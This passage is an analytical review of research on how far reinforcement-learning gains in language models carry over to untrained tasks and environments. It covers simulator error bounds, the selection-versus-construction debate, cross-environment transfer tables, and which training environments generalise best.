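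The worst case occurs only when the agent can't undo its errors. Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to show that their bound is exact. In one version the agent stays in a rewarding state forever, while in the other it has a small chance at each step of falling permanently into a state with no reward. An agent that can hand an expired session to the user and carry on would lose much less reward. Recovery skills could therefore matter more as tasks get longer.

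The loss from training in an inaccurate simulator is also limited. In the real world, the policy that is best in the simulator falls short of the best possible policy by at most twice the simulator's largest error in predicting a policy's value.

In the usual form of the lemma, the penalty for wrong transitions grows with the square of the effective horizon (roughly the number of future steps that count towards the return), while the penalty for wrong rewards grows only in proportion to the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are less severe than transition errors. That conclusion applies when the reward error is small in every state. A grader that overlooks Mishra's resignation letter is completely wrong about that outcome, so the lemma gives no useful guarantee in this case.

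The survey also covers simulators learned from data. Researchers measure the accuracy of these simulators on the situations in that data, so the bound has an extra term for how far the trained policy departs from the one that collected the data. For example, a simulated customer built from recorded conversations may respond unrealistically if RL changes the agent's behaviour enough to lead to conversations unlike any of the recordings.

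### Does RL select behaviour or build it?

The theory so far assumes that RL can teach the model what the training tasks require, but researchers disagree about how much RL teaches. It may mostly select among behaviours that the pretrained model already produces occasionally, or it may build new ones.

Much of the argument is about *pass@N*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL-trained models do better than their base models (the same models before RL) with few attempts, but that the base models catch up as the number of attempts grows. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems in 5% of attempts. RL might then raise the first rate to 90% and lower the second to zero, making the model more useful but reducing the range of problems it can solve. The average success rate on a single attempt would rise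 from 5% to 45%, but with 64 attempts the base model would solve 96% of the problems on average and the trained model only 50%.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) provide the strongest recent theoretical support for the selection view in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. They analyse a simplified language model whose internal features stay fixed while RL adjusts its last layer. Each prompt has one correct answer, and the model earns a reward only if the entire answer is right. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, RL can make it do so reliably after a number of reward checks roughly proportional to 1/α. If the base model does no better than random guessing, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the length of the answer, a limit they call the base-model barrier.

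If an answer has 20 tokens with 10 options for each, a random guess is right once in 10²⁰ attempts, so the model will almost never get a reward. But if a grader checks the answer after every token, the model can settle one token at a time and needs at most 200 guesses. Similarly, in the proof, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the answer's length when the model gets correct feedback on each step (called process rewards). The base model then needs a reasonable chance of producing only the next token, rather than the whole answer.

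The barrier is a worst-case result for an artificial model. Most real tasks have many acceptable answers, which makes it easier to find one by chance. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems. The trained version did better overall, but neither found a correct answer to the hardest problems. This fits the theory, although a test with 64 attempts per problem could easily miss rare successes.

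In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly varied a base model's chance of solving a problem before RL. The original 7-billion-parameter model solved one competition problem in 3.9% of attempts. RL with a reward for the final answer alone raised this to 10%. When a judging model also gave partial credit for five parts of the solution, the rate reached 92%. They then trained a copy of the model to avoid the correct answer, so that it started at 0%. It stayed at 0% with either reward, although it learned some of the intermediate steps with partial credit.

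Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour with negligible support in the base model, but their mathematics result supports a weaker claim. The behaviour was already present in 3.9% of attempts, and when they removed it, RL didn't restore the full solution. They also trained and tested on the same problem, with a grader that had access to the route to the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether what RL teaches transfers to other problems. It does show that the type of reward can matter as much as how often the behaviour occurs before training.

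The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a long job consists of many steps. Suppose a job requires 30 correct steps, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the job about once in a billion attempts, so an experimenter would never see it succeed. If RL on shorter tasks raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the job 74% of the time. RL has only made the correct steps more frequent, but the model can now do a job that it practically never completed before.

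### What each view predicts for transfer

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, turn the selection view into a formula for transfer. In their model, the policy first picks a strategy z and then carries it out. With a single training task x, the chance of picking strategy z on an untrained task x′ changes as follows:

π_after(z | x′) ∝ π_before(z | x′) × [π_after(z | x) / π_before(z | x)]ᶜ

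The exponent c is the overlap between the model's internal features for the two tasks. It has the same role as distance in the smoothing model. The change in preference carries over fully when c is 1 and not at all when c is 0.

Suppose a blocked agent keeps trying half the time and hands over to the user the other half. In training there is no user, so only persistence earns a reward, and RL shifts the split to 90/10. On an untrained task with an overlap of one half, the formula gives a split of 75/25. If that task involves a timeout, where only trying again works, the agent's success rate rises from 50% to as much as 75%. If it involves a sign-in page, where only handing over works, the rate falls from 50% to 25% at best. The overlap is the same in both cases, so a developer can't predict from similarity alone whether transfer will help or harm. The exponential model doesn't account for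 the harm, because its gains never turn negative.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether RL on mathematics changed the strategies used by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the model before training and another 16 after, then used a language model to group the answers by approach. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the selection view predicts. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers. Some of these approaches may be new, though others are probably ones the base model uses too rarely to show up in 16 attempts.

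If RL mainly selects among behaviours learned in pretraining, transfer could be broad and quick, because the model already has the useful behaviour in many fields and RL only has to make it more likely. Transfer should then fail on tasks for which the pretrained model has no workable approach. If RL builds new behaviour, performance could improve even on those tasks. This would probably require rewards for partial progress, or shorter tasks that teach the necessary skills, and the gains would carry over to an untrained task only if it uses the same skills.

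One way to test whether RL creates new abilities is to give a model many attempts at an untrained task, before and after RL on other tasks, and see whether it then solves problems it never solved before. On a planning task called BoxNet, RL on mathematics raised the Qwen model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Even the gain at 1,024 attempts doesn't establish a new ability, because Cheng and colleagues prove that RL can produce such a gain by making rare strategies more common. A successful strategy that appears once in 10,000 attempts will show up in only about 10% of sets of 1,024. If RL makes it a hundred times more common, it will show up in nearly all of them.

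Customers benefit whether RL selects skills the model already has or builds new ones from simpler parts, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is useless to them until training makes it reliable. The difference matters more to a developer who wants to train a model for a new kind of work. If RL mostly selects existing skills, the developer will need better pretraining or worked examples from that field before RL environments help much. If RL can build new skills, environments that reward intermediate steps might be enough.

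## How much do RL gains carry over to environments a model was not trained in?

For their comparison of held-in and held-out gains, Xi and colleagues used two open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which have 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained both with GRPO in five text environments:

- **WebShop**, a simulated shopping site where the agent searches and clicks to find a product that fits a request
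- **SearchQA**, factual questions to answer with the help of a search engine
- **TextCraft**, a game of crafting items by Minecraft's recipes
- **ALFWorld**, a household in which the agent has to find objects, heat, cool or clean them, and put them somewhere
- **BabyAI**, a grid world in which the agent walks to objects, picks them up and opens doors

The test sets had 90 to 400 tasks, and each score is an average over eight attempts per task. Averaging removes much of the luck in individual attempts, but not the differences between training runs.

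### From easy tasks to hard ones

Xi and colleagues sorted the tasks in each environment into easy and hard by how well the 7B model did on them before training. Training on only WebShop's easy tasks raised the model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks raised it to 81.4, so training on easy tasks produced 94% of the gain from training on hard ones. That share was 93–94% in ALFWorld and BabyAI, 76% in TextCraft and 64% in SearchQA. In two of the five environments, the 3B model did better on hard tasks after training on easy ones than after training on hard ones.

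These figures are impressive, but a task counted as "hard" only because the untrained model tended to fail at it, and it may often have failed because it didn't know how to operate the environment. In BabyAI, training on easy tasks cut the 3B model's average attempt from about 11 turns to 4. In WebShop, learning how the search box and product pages work helps with both easy and hard requests. So the result is weak evidence that training on bugs that take an hour to fix prepares a model for a week-long project.

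Transfer from easy to hard tasks looks weaker in mathematics, where problems have no interface to learn. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Models trained on the easier levels struggled with harder problems, while those trained on the harder levels also did well on easier ones.

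### From one environment to another

Gains were far smaller outside the training environment. On average, RL raised the 7B model's score by 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and by 3.4 points in the four other environments. For the 3B model, the averages were 50.7 and 3.3. So about 8% of the gain carried over for the 7B model and about 7% for the 3B model.

Individual results vary widely around the averages. This table shows the change in the 7B model's score, in points, with the gain in the training environment in bold.

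| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

Across both models, 28 of the 40 pairs of different environments show a gain and 12 show a loss.

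The 7B model gained the most when it was trained in SearchQA and tested in WebShop, which Xi and colleagues attributed to better searching. The untrained model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search bar, which returned many irrelevant products. In SearchQA, the model learned to search for the key details and to pick the useful parts out of long results.

Training in SearchQA produced 32% of the WebShop gain that training in WebShop did, but training in WebShop produced only 14% of the SearchQA gain that training in SearchQA did. This contradicts the simple model of smoothing, in which the distance between two tasks is the same in both directions. The difference may arise because SearchQA requires an agent to refine failed queries, and WebShop gives less practice at this. An agent trained in ALFWorld did even worse on one SearchQA question that Xi and colleagues examined,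 repeating almost the same search until it failed.

The gains also depended heavily on the test environment. Training in other environments raised the 7B model's BabyAI score by 10.6 points on average, but did not improve its scores on SearchQA (−0.1) or ALFWorld (−1.4). Xi and colleagues suggest that skills transfer easily to BabyAI and TextCraft because neither requires much knowledge of the world. They attribute the difficulty of SearchQA and ALFWorld to strict checking of actions and sparse feedback. ALFWorld, for example, returns the message "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, which doesn't identify the mistake.

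Part of this explanation doesn't fit their own classification of the environments. TextCraft also checks actions strictly and gives only an all-or-nothing reward, yet both models improved there after training in any of the other four environments, so strict checking and sparse feedback alone can't be enough to block transfer.

### Did a list of actions cause the worst failure?

The 7B model's score in WebShop fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference in interface. BabyAI shows the agent a list of valid actions at every turn, and they argue that the agent came to depend on the list and struggled to choose valid actions without it.

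This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, developers could easily fix the problem. But Xi and colleagues based it on failed attempts and didn't train a second agent without the list for comparison. Their results for the smaller 3B model also count against it, because that model trained with the same list and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Dependence on the list doesn't by itself explain why the larger model got worse at shopping while the smaller one improved.

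Two Stanford students ran the missing comparison as a course project. They trained the 3B model in BabyAI twice, once with the list of valid actions at every turn and once with only a few fixed examples. Both versions improved by about 5 points in BabyAI. In ALFWorld, both succeeded in about one game in 80, exactly as often as the untrained model. Adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld made no difference.

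The students also took the list away in BabyAI after training. The model trained with the list lost 4.8 points and the model trained without it lost 4.2, so the first depended on the list hardly more than the second. The untrained model lost 8.5 points.

They conclude that the training distribution is the cause. BabyAI rewards an agent for heading straight to a visible object, whereas ALFWorld requires it to search several rooms and remember what it has done. In one attempt, the trained agent had to heat an apple and put it in the bin. It went to the fridge, found no apple, picked up a potato instead and got stuck trying to use it.

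The students' design is better suited to finding a cause, because they changed one thing and held the rest fixed. But their experiment is much smaller, with one training run per version, and ALFWorld was a poor test for the effect because their untrained model already scored only about 1%, which left almost no room for a drop. In Xi and colleagues' set-up, BabyAI training cut the 3B model's ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 4.5. The students also didn't test the 7B model or WebShop, where the largest drop occurred. The potato example doesn't establish much either, since the untrained model failed just as often.

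The list is probably not the main problem for the 3B model, and nobody has shown what went wrong in the 7B model. The students' explanation remains a guess. Testing it would require varying the structure of the training tasks while keeping the interface the same. Both explanations could be partly right, because an agent can learn a poor search strategy and also come to rely on a convenience.

### Adding a second environment

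Even if skills rarely spread from one environment to another, a developer can train a model in both. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then another, for all 20 ordered pairs. In 15 of the 20 cases, the agent's final score was lower than that of an agent trained only in the second environment, and the average difference over all 20 was −2.3 points. Xi and colleagues nevertheless report that training in both generally matched or exceeded training in the second environment alone. The earlier training may have made learning in the second environment faster.

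The agents did retain most of what they had learned. Scores in the first environment fell by only 2 points on average after training in the second. The largest drop was in TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA. Agents that trained in all five environments in turn performed similarly to an agent that trained on a mixture of all five.

A developer can build a model that is good at many things despite weak transfer, because training in new environments adds new gains and mostly preserves earlier ones. But the developer has to build an environment for each large gain.

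Training can still make a model worse in environments it wasn't trained in. After training in TextCraft, the 7B model scored 38.3 in WebShop, which it had never trained in. After further training in BabyAI, its WebShop score fell to 23.0. A developer who tested only the two training environments would have seen some forgetting in TextCraft and a large gain in BabyAI, but missed the loss in WebShop.

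### The same training can help one model and hurt another

The two models Xi and colleagues studied reacted in opposite ways to BabyAI, even though they come from the same family. Cheng and colleagues compared models from different families, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They used the same algorithm to train both for 200 steps on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics.

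The two models moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14. Two of these reversals involve a change of less than one point in at least one model and could easily be noise, but others are large. A selection, in points:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACPBench | Planning | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | +4.9 | −2.2 |
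| ToolUse | Calling software tools | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| CoQA | Answering questions about a text | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | −6.6 | −1.2 |

Both models improved on only two of the 14 benchmarks, CoQA and a coding test. Both declined on four, including two safety tests.

The average change outside mathematics was +3.4 points for Qwen3 and +0.9 for Gemma 3, but without CoQA the averages fall to +0.5 and −1.1. Qwen3 scored only 11.8 on CoQA before training, which suggests it often failed to answer in the expected form. Its 42-point gain after mathematics training may well come more from learning to answer in that form than from understanding texts better.

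Cheng and colleagues give an example of the opposite problem. A ToolUse question asked for five facts about axolotls. Before RL, Qwen3 made one correct request to the right tool and got full marks. After RL, it made the same correct request, but instead of stopping there, it made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, so the grader marked it wrong.

The experiment doesn't isolate the model family as the cause, because the Qwen3 model had only been pretrained, while the Gemma 3 model had also been trained to follow instructions. The training also worked much better on Qwen3, which gained an average of 12 points across four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 2 for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 therefore had little gain to carry over, but its scores on some unrelated benchmarks still changed by 8 or 9 points, so side effects don't have to be proportional to what a model learns on the training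 tasks.

Outside the training domain, early results also don't predict later ones well. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen3's scores over the first 200 training steps and used them to predict scores up to step 350. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. A developer who wants to know how a longer run will affect tasks the model wasn't trained on probably has to finish the run and test the model.

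### What a held-out test set can show

Most published evidence that RL generalises comes from neither unfamiliar environments nor unrelated benchmarks. It comes from the test questions of the benchmark that supplied the training questions. Chen and colleagues checked how much such a test can reveal by deliberately cheating. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training set and another on its test set, then compared the two on the test set. Their measure, the *Oracle Performance Gap*, is

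gap = (score after training on test set − score after training on training set) ÷ score after training on test set

Before RL training, the 7B Qwen2.5 model scored 52.2% on HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions. Training on the training set raised its score to 75.2%, and training on the test questions instead raised it to 75.6%, a gap of 0.5%. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, the gap ranged from −0.8% to 1.1%. Chen and colleagues also found small gaps with another RL algorithm, with a Llama model, and on benchmarks of medicine, logic and questions that require several facts.

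The measure can understate differences because it divides by the whole score rather than the improvement. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 3B model gained 4.0 points when trained on the training set and 5.0 when trained on the test set. The gap is only 1.1% by this measure, but it is about a fifth of the possible gain. On HeadQA, where RL helped much more, the 7B model got 98% of the possible gain without seeing the test questions.

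*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar pattern using a different method. After RL on half of the questions in MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, without using the answers, models scored almost the same on both halves.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are no longer a good measure of progress in generalisation, because the training and test questions are too alike. That seems right. Even so, rewarding correct final answers evidently didn't make the 7B model trained on MATH's test set memorise the questions under these conditions. It reached only 74%, whereas a model that had memorised the answers would have scored close to 100%. The near-zero gap also shows that what it learned applied about equally well to new questions of the same kind.

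Transfer is therefore close to complete for new instances of a trained task. Chen and colleagues tested what happens further from the training questions. They collected 44,785 problems and measured how similar they were in meaning, then trained a model on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster and tested it on five groups at increasing distances. The 7B model's gain shrank from 7.25 points in the nearest group to 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25 in the next three, and in the farthest group it scored 2.5 points below the untrained model. The 3B model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75.

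This is close to a direct measurement of smoothing by transfer. With 80 problems in each group, a loss of 2.5 points is two problems, so the evidence that transfer turns negative is weak. The evidence for a steady decline is stronger because the decline appears in both models. It also occurred entirely within question answering, with no change of tools or interface.

Chen and colleagues also rewrote mathematics problems to include a false rule, such as a different order of operations, and asked the models to follow it. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2%, and in one example it used the normal order of operations. They take this as evidence that the models recite what they know instead of reasoning. But they report no score on the altered problems for the models before RL, so the test doesn't show whether RL reduced this weakness, worsened it or had no effect.

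### Does RL transfer better than imitation?

An earlier, influential paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), reported a more hopeful result. It compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked examples. The models practised an arithmetic task and a navigation task, then faced images or rules that training hadn't included, such as a different value for a playing card. The gains from RL carried over to both, while models trained with SFT struggled on the visual tests. RL also improved the models' ability to recognise what was in a picture, although it rewarded only the final outcome. SFT was still useful as a first stage because it stabilised the format of the answers, which RL could then build on.

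The title's positive claim has held up in a narrower form. A new rule in a familiar game leaves most of the environment unchanged, so the result is closer to Xi and colleagues' success on hard WebShop tasks than to their attempts to move an agent from BabyAI to WebShop. It is compatible with a share of 7 or 8% across environments, because the training and test environments differed much more in that experiment.

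In later comparisons, models still mostly lose less ability after RL than after SFT. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned their two models on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. Gemma 3 then did worse on all 14 outside benchmarks, and its score on one coding test fell from 30.5 to 8.9. Qwen3 did worse on ten and better on four. The researchers' theoretical explanation is that RL strengthens every strategy that earns a reward and preserves the model's existing preferences among them, while SFT strengthens only the strategies in the examples.

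Some of the apparent damage from SFT may be superficial, however. Both fine-tuned models scored zero on HaluEval, where the answer is "Yes" or "No". Even guessing should do better, so the models were probably not answering in the required form.

Qwen3 also learned more from SFT than from RL, scoring 63.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after SFT and 33.1% after RL. It also did better after SFT on GPQA-Diamond, which is unrelated to the training problems. The SFT examples came from a stronger model of the same family, which may explain why Qwen3 benefited more than Gemma 3. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) acknowledges that SFT on a stronger model's output can match or beat RL in some settings, and proposes filtering the examples so that SFT generalises better. If better examples can close much of the gap, part of RL's advantage comes from the data it trains on rather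 than from rewards themselves.

Chen and colleagues found a near-zero gap between training on the test set and training on the training set for RL, but a gap of 5–36% for SFT. These figures look like stronger support for the original slogan, but the SFT baseline was weak. On MATH, the 3B model scored 62.2% with no further training and 31.0% after SFT on worked solutions. This SFT recipe damaged the model, so we can infer little from it about how well a good recipe would transfer.

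"SFT memorises, RL generalises" is therefore too simple. In these experiments, RL usually harms other abilities less than SFT does, but that doesn't mean it improves the model on tasks it wasn't trained on, and Cheng and colleagues also found many losses after RL.

### Robots in simulation and outside it

Robotics offers a test of whether RL gains carry over to a physical setting. Developers now build robot controllers from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. RL produced near-zero gains for one such model, Alibaba's Qwen-VLA, on robot benchmarks outside its RL environment.

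*RLinf-VLA* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. RL in simulation raised one model's average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, from 42% to 98%. In a preliminary trial on a physical robot, models trained this way also did better than models trained with SFT alone. Both findings can be true, because moving from simulation to a physical robot may leave the task much the same, while a different benchmark can require different movements with different objects. For example, a robot that has learned to stack cups in simulation could plausibly stack real cups but be no better at opening a drawer.

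### From small experiments to large training runs

None of the language models in these experiments has more than 14 billion parameters. Small models often fail for basic reasons, such as writing an invalid command or repeating a search, and RL in one environment can fix those faults in ways that only work there. A frontier model can usually operate an unfamiliar tool before RL begins. Its gains might carry over more because it already has general skills to strengthen, or less because it has already learned the easy general lessons. The results for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters barely help predict which is more likely, since the share of gains that carried over was 7% for one size and 8% for the other.

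The narrow training matters at least as much. Xi and colleagues' 7–8% figure comes from models trained in a single environment, and their largest mixture contained five. Developers train models in far more, such as the 147 used for Avalon-M1. A model trained in only one environment can earn its reward with habits that work nowhere else. Many of those habits would fail in a broad mixture, which might push the model towards more general ones. Cheng and colleagues found that adding just 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics training data raised Qwen3's planning score by another 6 points, but lowered its tool-use score by 2.

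The test environments also differ from real use in several ways. WebShop and ALFWorld are unfamiliar to an agent trained in BabyAI, but they are short, tidy games with automatic graders. A customer's request can be unfamiliar, long and messy, and have no automatic grader, which would tend to reduce transfer. But a model trained in hundreds of environments will often receive requests that resemble at least one of them. The developer of such a model needs to know how much adding another environment would improve performance on tasks that the existing ones don't cover, and an experiment with five environments can't provide a good estimate of that.

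## Which environments produce skills that carry further?

A developer who can't build an environment for every job could try to get more transfer from each environment it does build. Realistic environments bring the trained tasks closer to customers' work, while varied and demanding ones might teach skills that spread further. In the simple model of smoothing, realism shortens d, the distance between training and use, and variety increases L, the distance over which skill spreads. With a fixed budget, the developer may have to choose between building one faithful copy of a company's systems and building a hundred cheap puzzles.

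### A simulated computer shop

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), who all work at the environment supplier Surge AI, argue for making training environments realistic. Their environment, Corecraft, simulates an online retailer of PC parts, where the model works in customer support. It contains more than 2,500 records, such as orders, warranties and rules about which parts fit together, and gives the model 23 tools.

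The simulation includes some of the problems found in real company data, such as conflicting timestamps and incomplete records. One search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate when there are more. When a task required every November order for a product, GPT-5.2 got ten results going back only to 18 November and treated them as the full list.

Experts wrote the tasks and a rubric for each one. A criterion might require the answer to point out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card. A judging model checks the agent's final answer, and the reward is the fraction of criteria the answer meets. An answer that meets four out of five criteria earns 0.8 in training but fails in evaluation, where it has to meet all of them.

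Mehta and colleagues gave GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, one pass through 1,000 of these tasks. Its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, compared with 33.49% for Claude Opus 4.5. It also improved on four tests outside Corecraft:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | Single function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% | +2.0 |
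| BFCL Parallel | Several calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | +4.5 |
| τ²-bench Retail | Customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% | +7.4 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% | +6.8 |

The Toolathlon result is the most interesting because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with selling PC parts. The model also became more consistent. The number of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19 out of 108.

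GLM 4.6 gained an average of 5.2 points on tests outside Corecraft, only slightly more than the 3.4 points that Xi and colleagues' 7B model gained on outside tests. Its outside gain was 45% of its gain on held-out Corecraft tasks, compared with the 7–8% that Xi and colleagues found. The percentage is higher mainly because GLM 4.6 gained only 11.4 points on the Corecraft tasks, which are scored strictly.

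The experiment also doesn't show that realism caused the gains. Mehta and colleagues didn't train the model on a degraded version of Corecraft, with synthetic tasks, simpler rubrics or fewer records, and they leave this comparison to future work. Practice on any 1,000 tasks that involve many tool calls might have helped as much. The researchers also suggest that the Toolathlon gains were broadest on tasks structured like Corecraft's, but they report category scores only for the trained model, so readers can't check where it improved.

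Corecraft is also varied and demanding. Its designers say they included records to support diverse, challenging tasks rather than to make the world as large as possible. Even if the environment caused the gains, the result is compatible with either answer. Surge would benefit commercially if developers concluded that expert-built environments are worth their high price.

### A puzzle that did less damage than a household

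In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue that realism isn't the main factor in how well skills carry over. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who described the four channels of the sim-to-real gap.) They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. Two of the environments, WebShop and ALFWorld, also appeared in Xi and colleagues' experiments. The other two were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target without getting it stuck, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory that works like ALFWorld but has more actions and harder tasks.

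The researchers looked for properties of the environments that might explain the differences in transfer. *State information richness* is how much the agent has to read at each step, measured by the average number of characters. *Planning complexity* is how hard it is to put together a long plan. They estimated this from the average length of the model's attempts before RL in that environment, counting every failure as 50 steps.

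The table shows these measures and how RL changed success rates, in points. The last column is an average over the three other environments, calculated from the reported scores.

| Trained in | Characters per state | Average attempt (steps) | Change where trained | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
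| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

The model got worse in all 12 cases where it was trained in one environment and tested in another, so better generalisation here means a smaller drop in success rate. Its success rate in SciWorld was 18.0% before RL, 13.0% after training in Sokoban and 10.0% after training in ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Sokoban requiring careful planning and giving the agent more text to sort through, whereas ALFWorld describes its rooms briefly.

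These measures are crude. The model failed most tasks in all four environments, so the average attempt length mostly reflects how often it failed rather than how far ahead it had to plan when it succeeded. Sokoban and ALFWorld differ by only two steps on this measure. Sokoban's state descriptions are long partly because the researchers listed the coordinates of every wall and object after the model failed to learn from the usual grid. The same puzzle drawn as a grid would probably look much less "rich".

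ALFWorld training also raised the model's score in its own environment much more than Sokoban training did, so it may have changed the model more. To check this, the researchers trained in Sokoban for twice as long, until the gain there reached 68.4 points. The average loss in other environments was then 4.7 points, still smaller than ALFWorld's 6.7. But the SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, slightly below the 10.0% after ALFWorld training. So once the model had learned as much from Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, it no longer did better at laboratory tasks than a model trained in ALFWorld's simulated household. Sokoban training still did less harm to WebShop performance, which was 36.9% after the longer run and 30.5% after ALFWorld training.

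The results also conflict with an earlier finding by Xi and colleagues, in which ALFWorld training raised a Qwen model's WebShop score by 5.7 points. Here, it lowered Llama's by 7.8. This may be because Llama had already been trained on WebShop before these runs, so it had more skill to lose. Without that earlier training, it almost never succeeded at WebShop.

ALFWorld is realistic only in comparison with Sokoban. Its kitchen is a list of objects such as "cabinet 16" and "drawer 5", and the agent acts by choosing from a menu of commands. Its poor result is a reason to doubt that a familiar setting is enough for good transfer, but it isn't much evidence about how well skills learned in a detailed simulation of a company would transfer.

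### Adding irrelevant detail

The ranking compares only four environments, which differ in many ways, and Liu and colleagues call it indicative rather than conclusive. They then ran a better test by changing a single environment. In half of the training attempts, they added details irrelevant to the goal, such as the colour of a wall, and kept the task, actions and rewards the same.

This raised the average score in other environments by 1.2 to 5.3 points compared with ordinary RL, depending on the training environment and starting model. Scores rose in 11 of 15 pairs, fell in three and stayed the same in one. The model learned about as much in the training environment as before. Liu and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 42.5%, but applying their formula to the scores they list gives at most 33%.

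The added detail reduced the damage from RL, but in 14 of the 15 pairs, the model still did worse than before RL.

Liu and colleagues take the experiment as causal evidence that richer states improve generalisation. But the added text was long and also varied randomly between attempts, so the benefit may come from the variation. A model that reads about a blue wall in one attempt and something else in the next has to learn which details to ignore. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph every time would separate the two explanations, because it would make the states longer without making them more varied.

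### Supervised training before RL

Llama almost never succeeded in SciWorld, and extensive RL there didn't help, as the selection view of RL predicts. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a second version on expert solutions from SciWorld, mixed with a model's attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. The table above shows results for this version. The mix contained nothing from Sokoban, so the researchers could compare environments that the examples covered with one they left out.

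Fine-tuning on examples from an environment helped preserve the model's performance there. After RL in Sokoban, the fine-tuned version's WebShop score fell from 38.3% to 34.0%, while the score of the version without these examples fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. The WebShop and ALFWorld examples included failed attempts, so a developer may not need expert demonstrations to preserve a skill the model already has.

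But the fine-tuned version lost more of its skill at Sokoban, the one environment left out of the supervised mix. After RL in WebShop, its Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other version's stayed at about 12–13%. The same happened after RL in ALFWorld. This drawback is less certain than the benefit, because it was seen in only one environment, where the model rarely succeeded anyway. Still, it suggests that a developer should make the supervised examples as broad as possible when the eventual use is unknown.

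Liu and colleagues also tested whether it helps for the model to reason in words before each action. Without reasoning, the version that had not seen the supervised examples gained slightly more from RL in ALFWorld (51.2 points, compared with 47.2), but its WebShop score fell to 0.8%, compared with 15.2% when it reasoned. A developer who looked only at ALFWorld would have chosen the version that did much worse in WebShop. Reasoning usually helped, though the effect was smaller or reversed in some other pairs.

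### Games against mathematics and code

If abstract puzzles and other games can teach general skills, a developer might prefer them to more familiar training tasks because they are cheap to run and easy to grade. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games, a second on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 coding problems. The games include puzzles, dungeon exploration and simple arcade games, all drawn as grids of text characters.

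They then tested the models on Reasoning Gym, using 3,100 short problems in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs. With up to about 32,000 tokens per answer, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Gain over the base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | |
| Code | 59.0% | +2.9 |
| Mathematics | 62.3% | +6.3 |
| Games | 63.5% | +7.4 |

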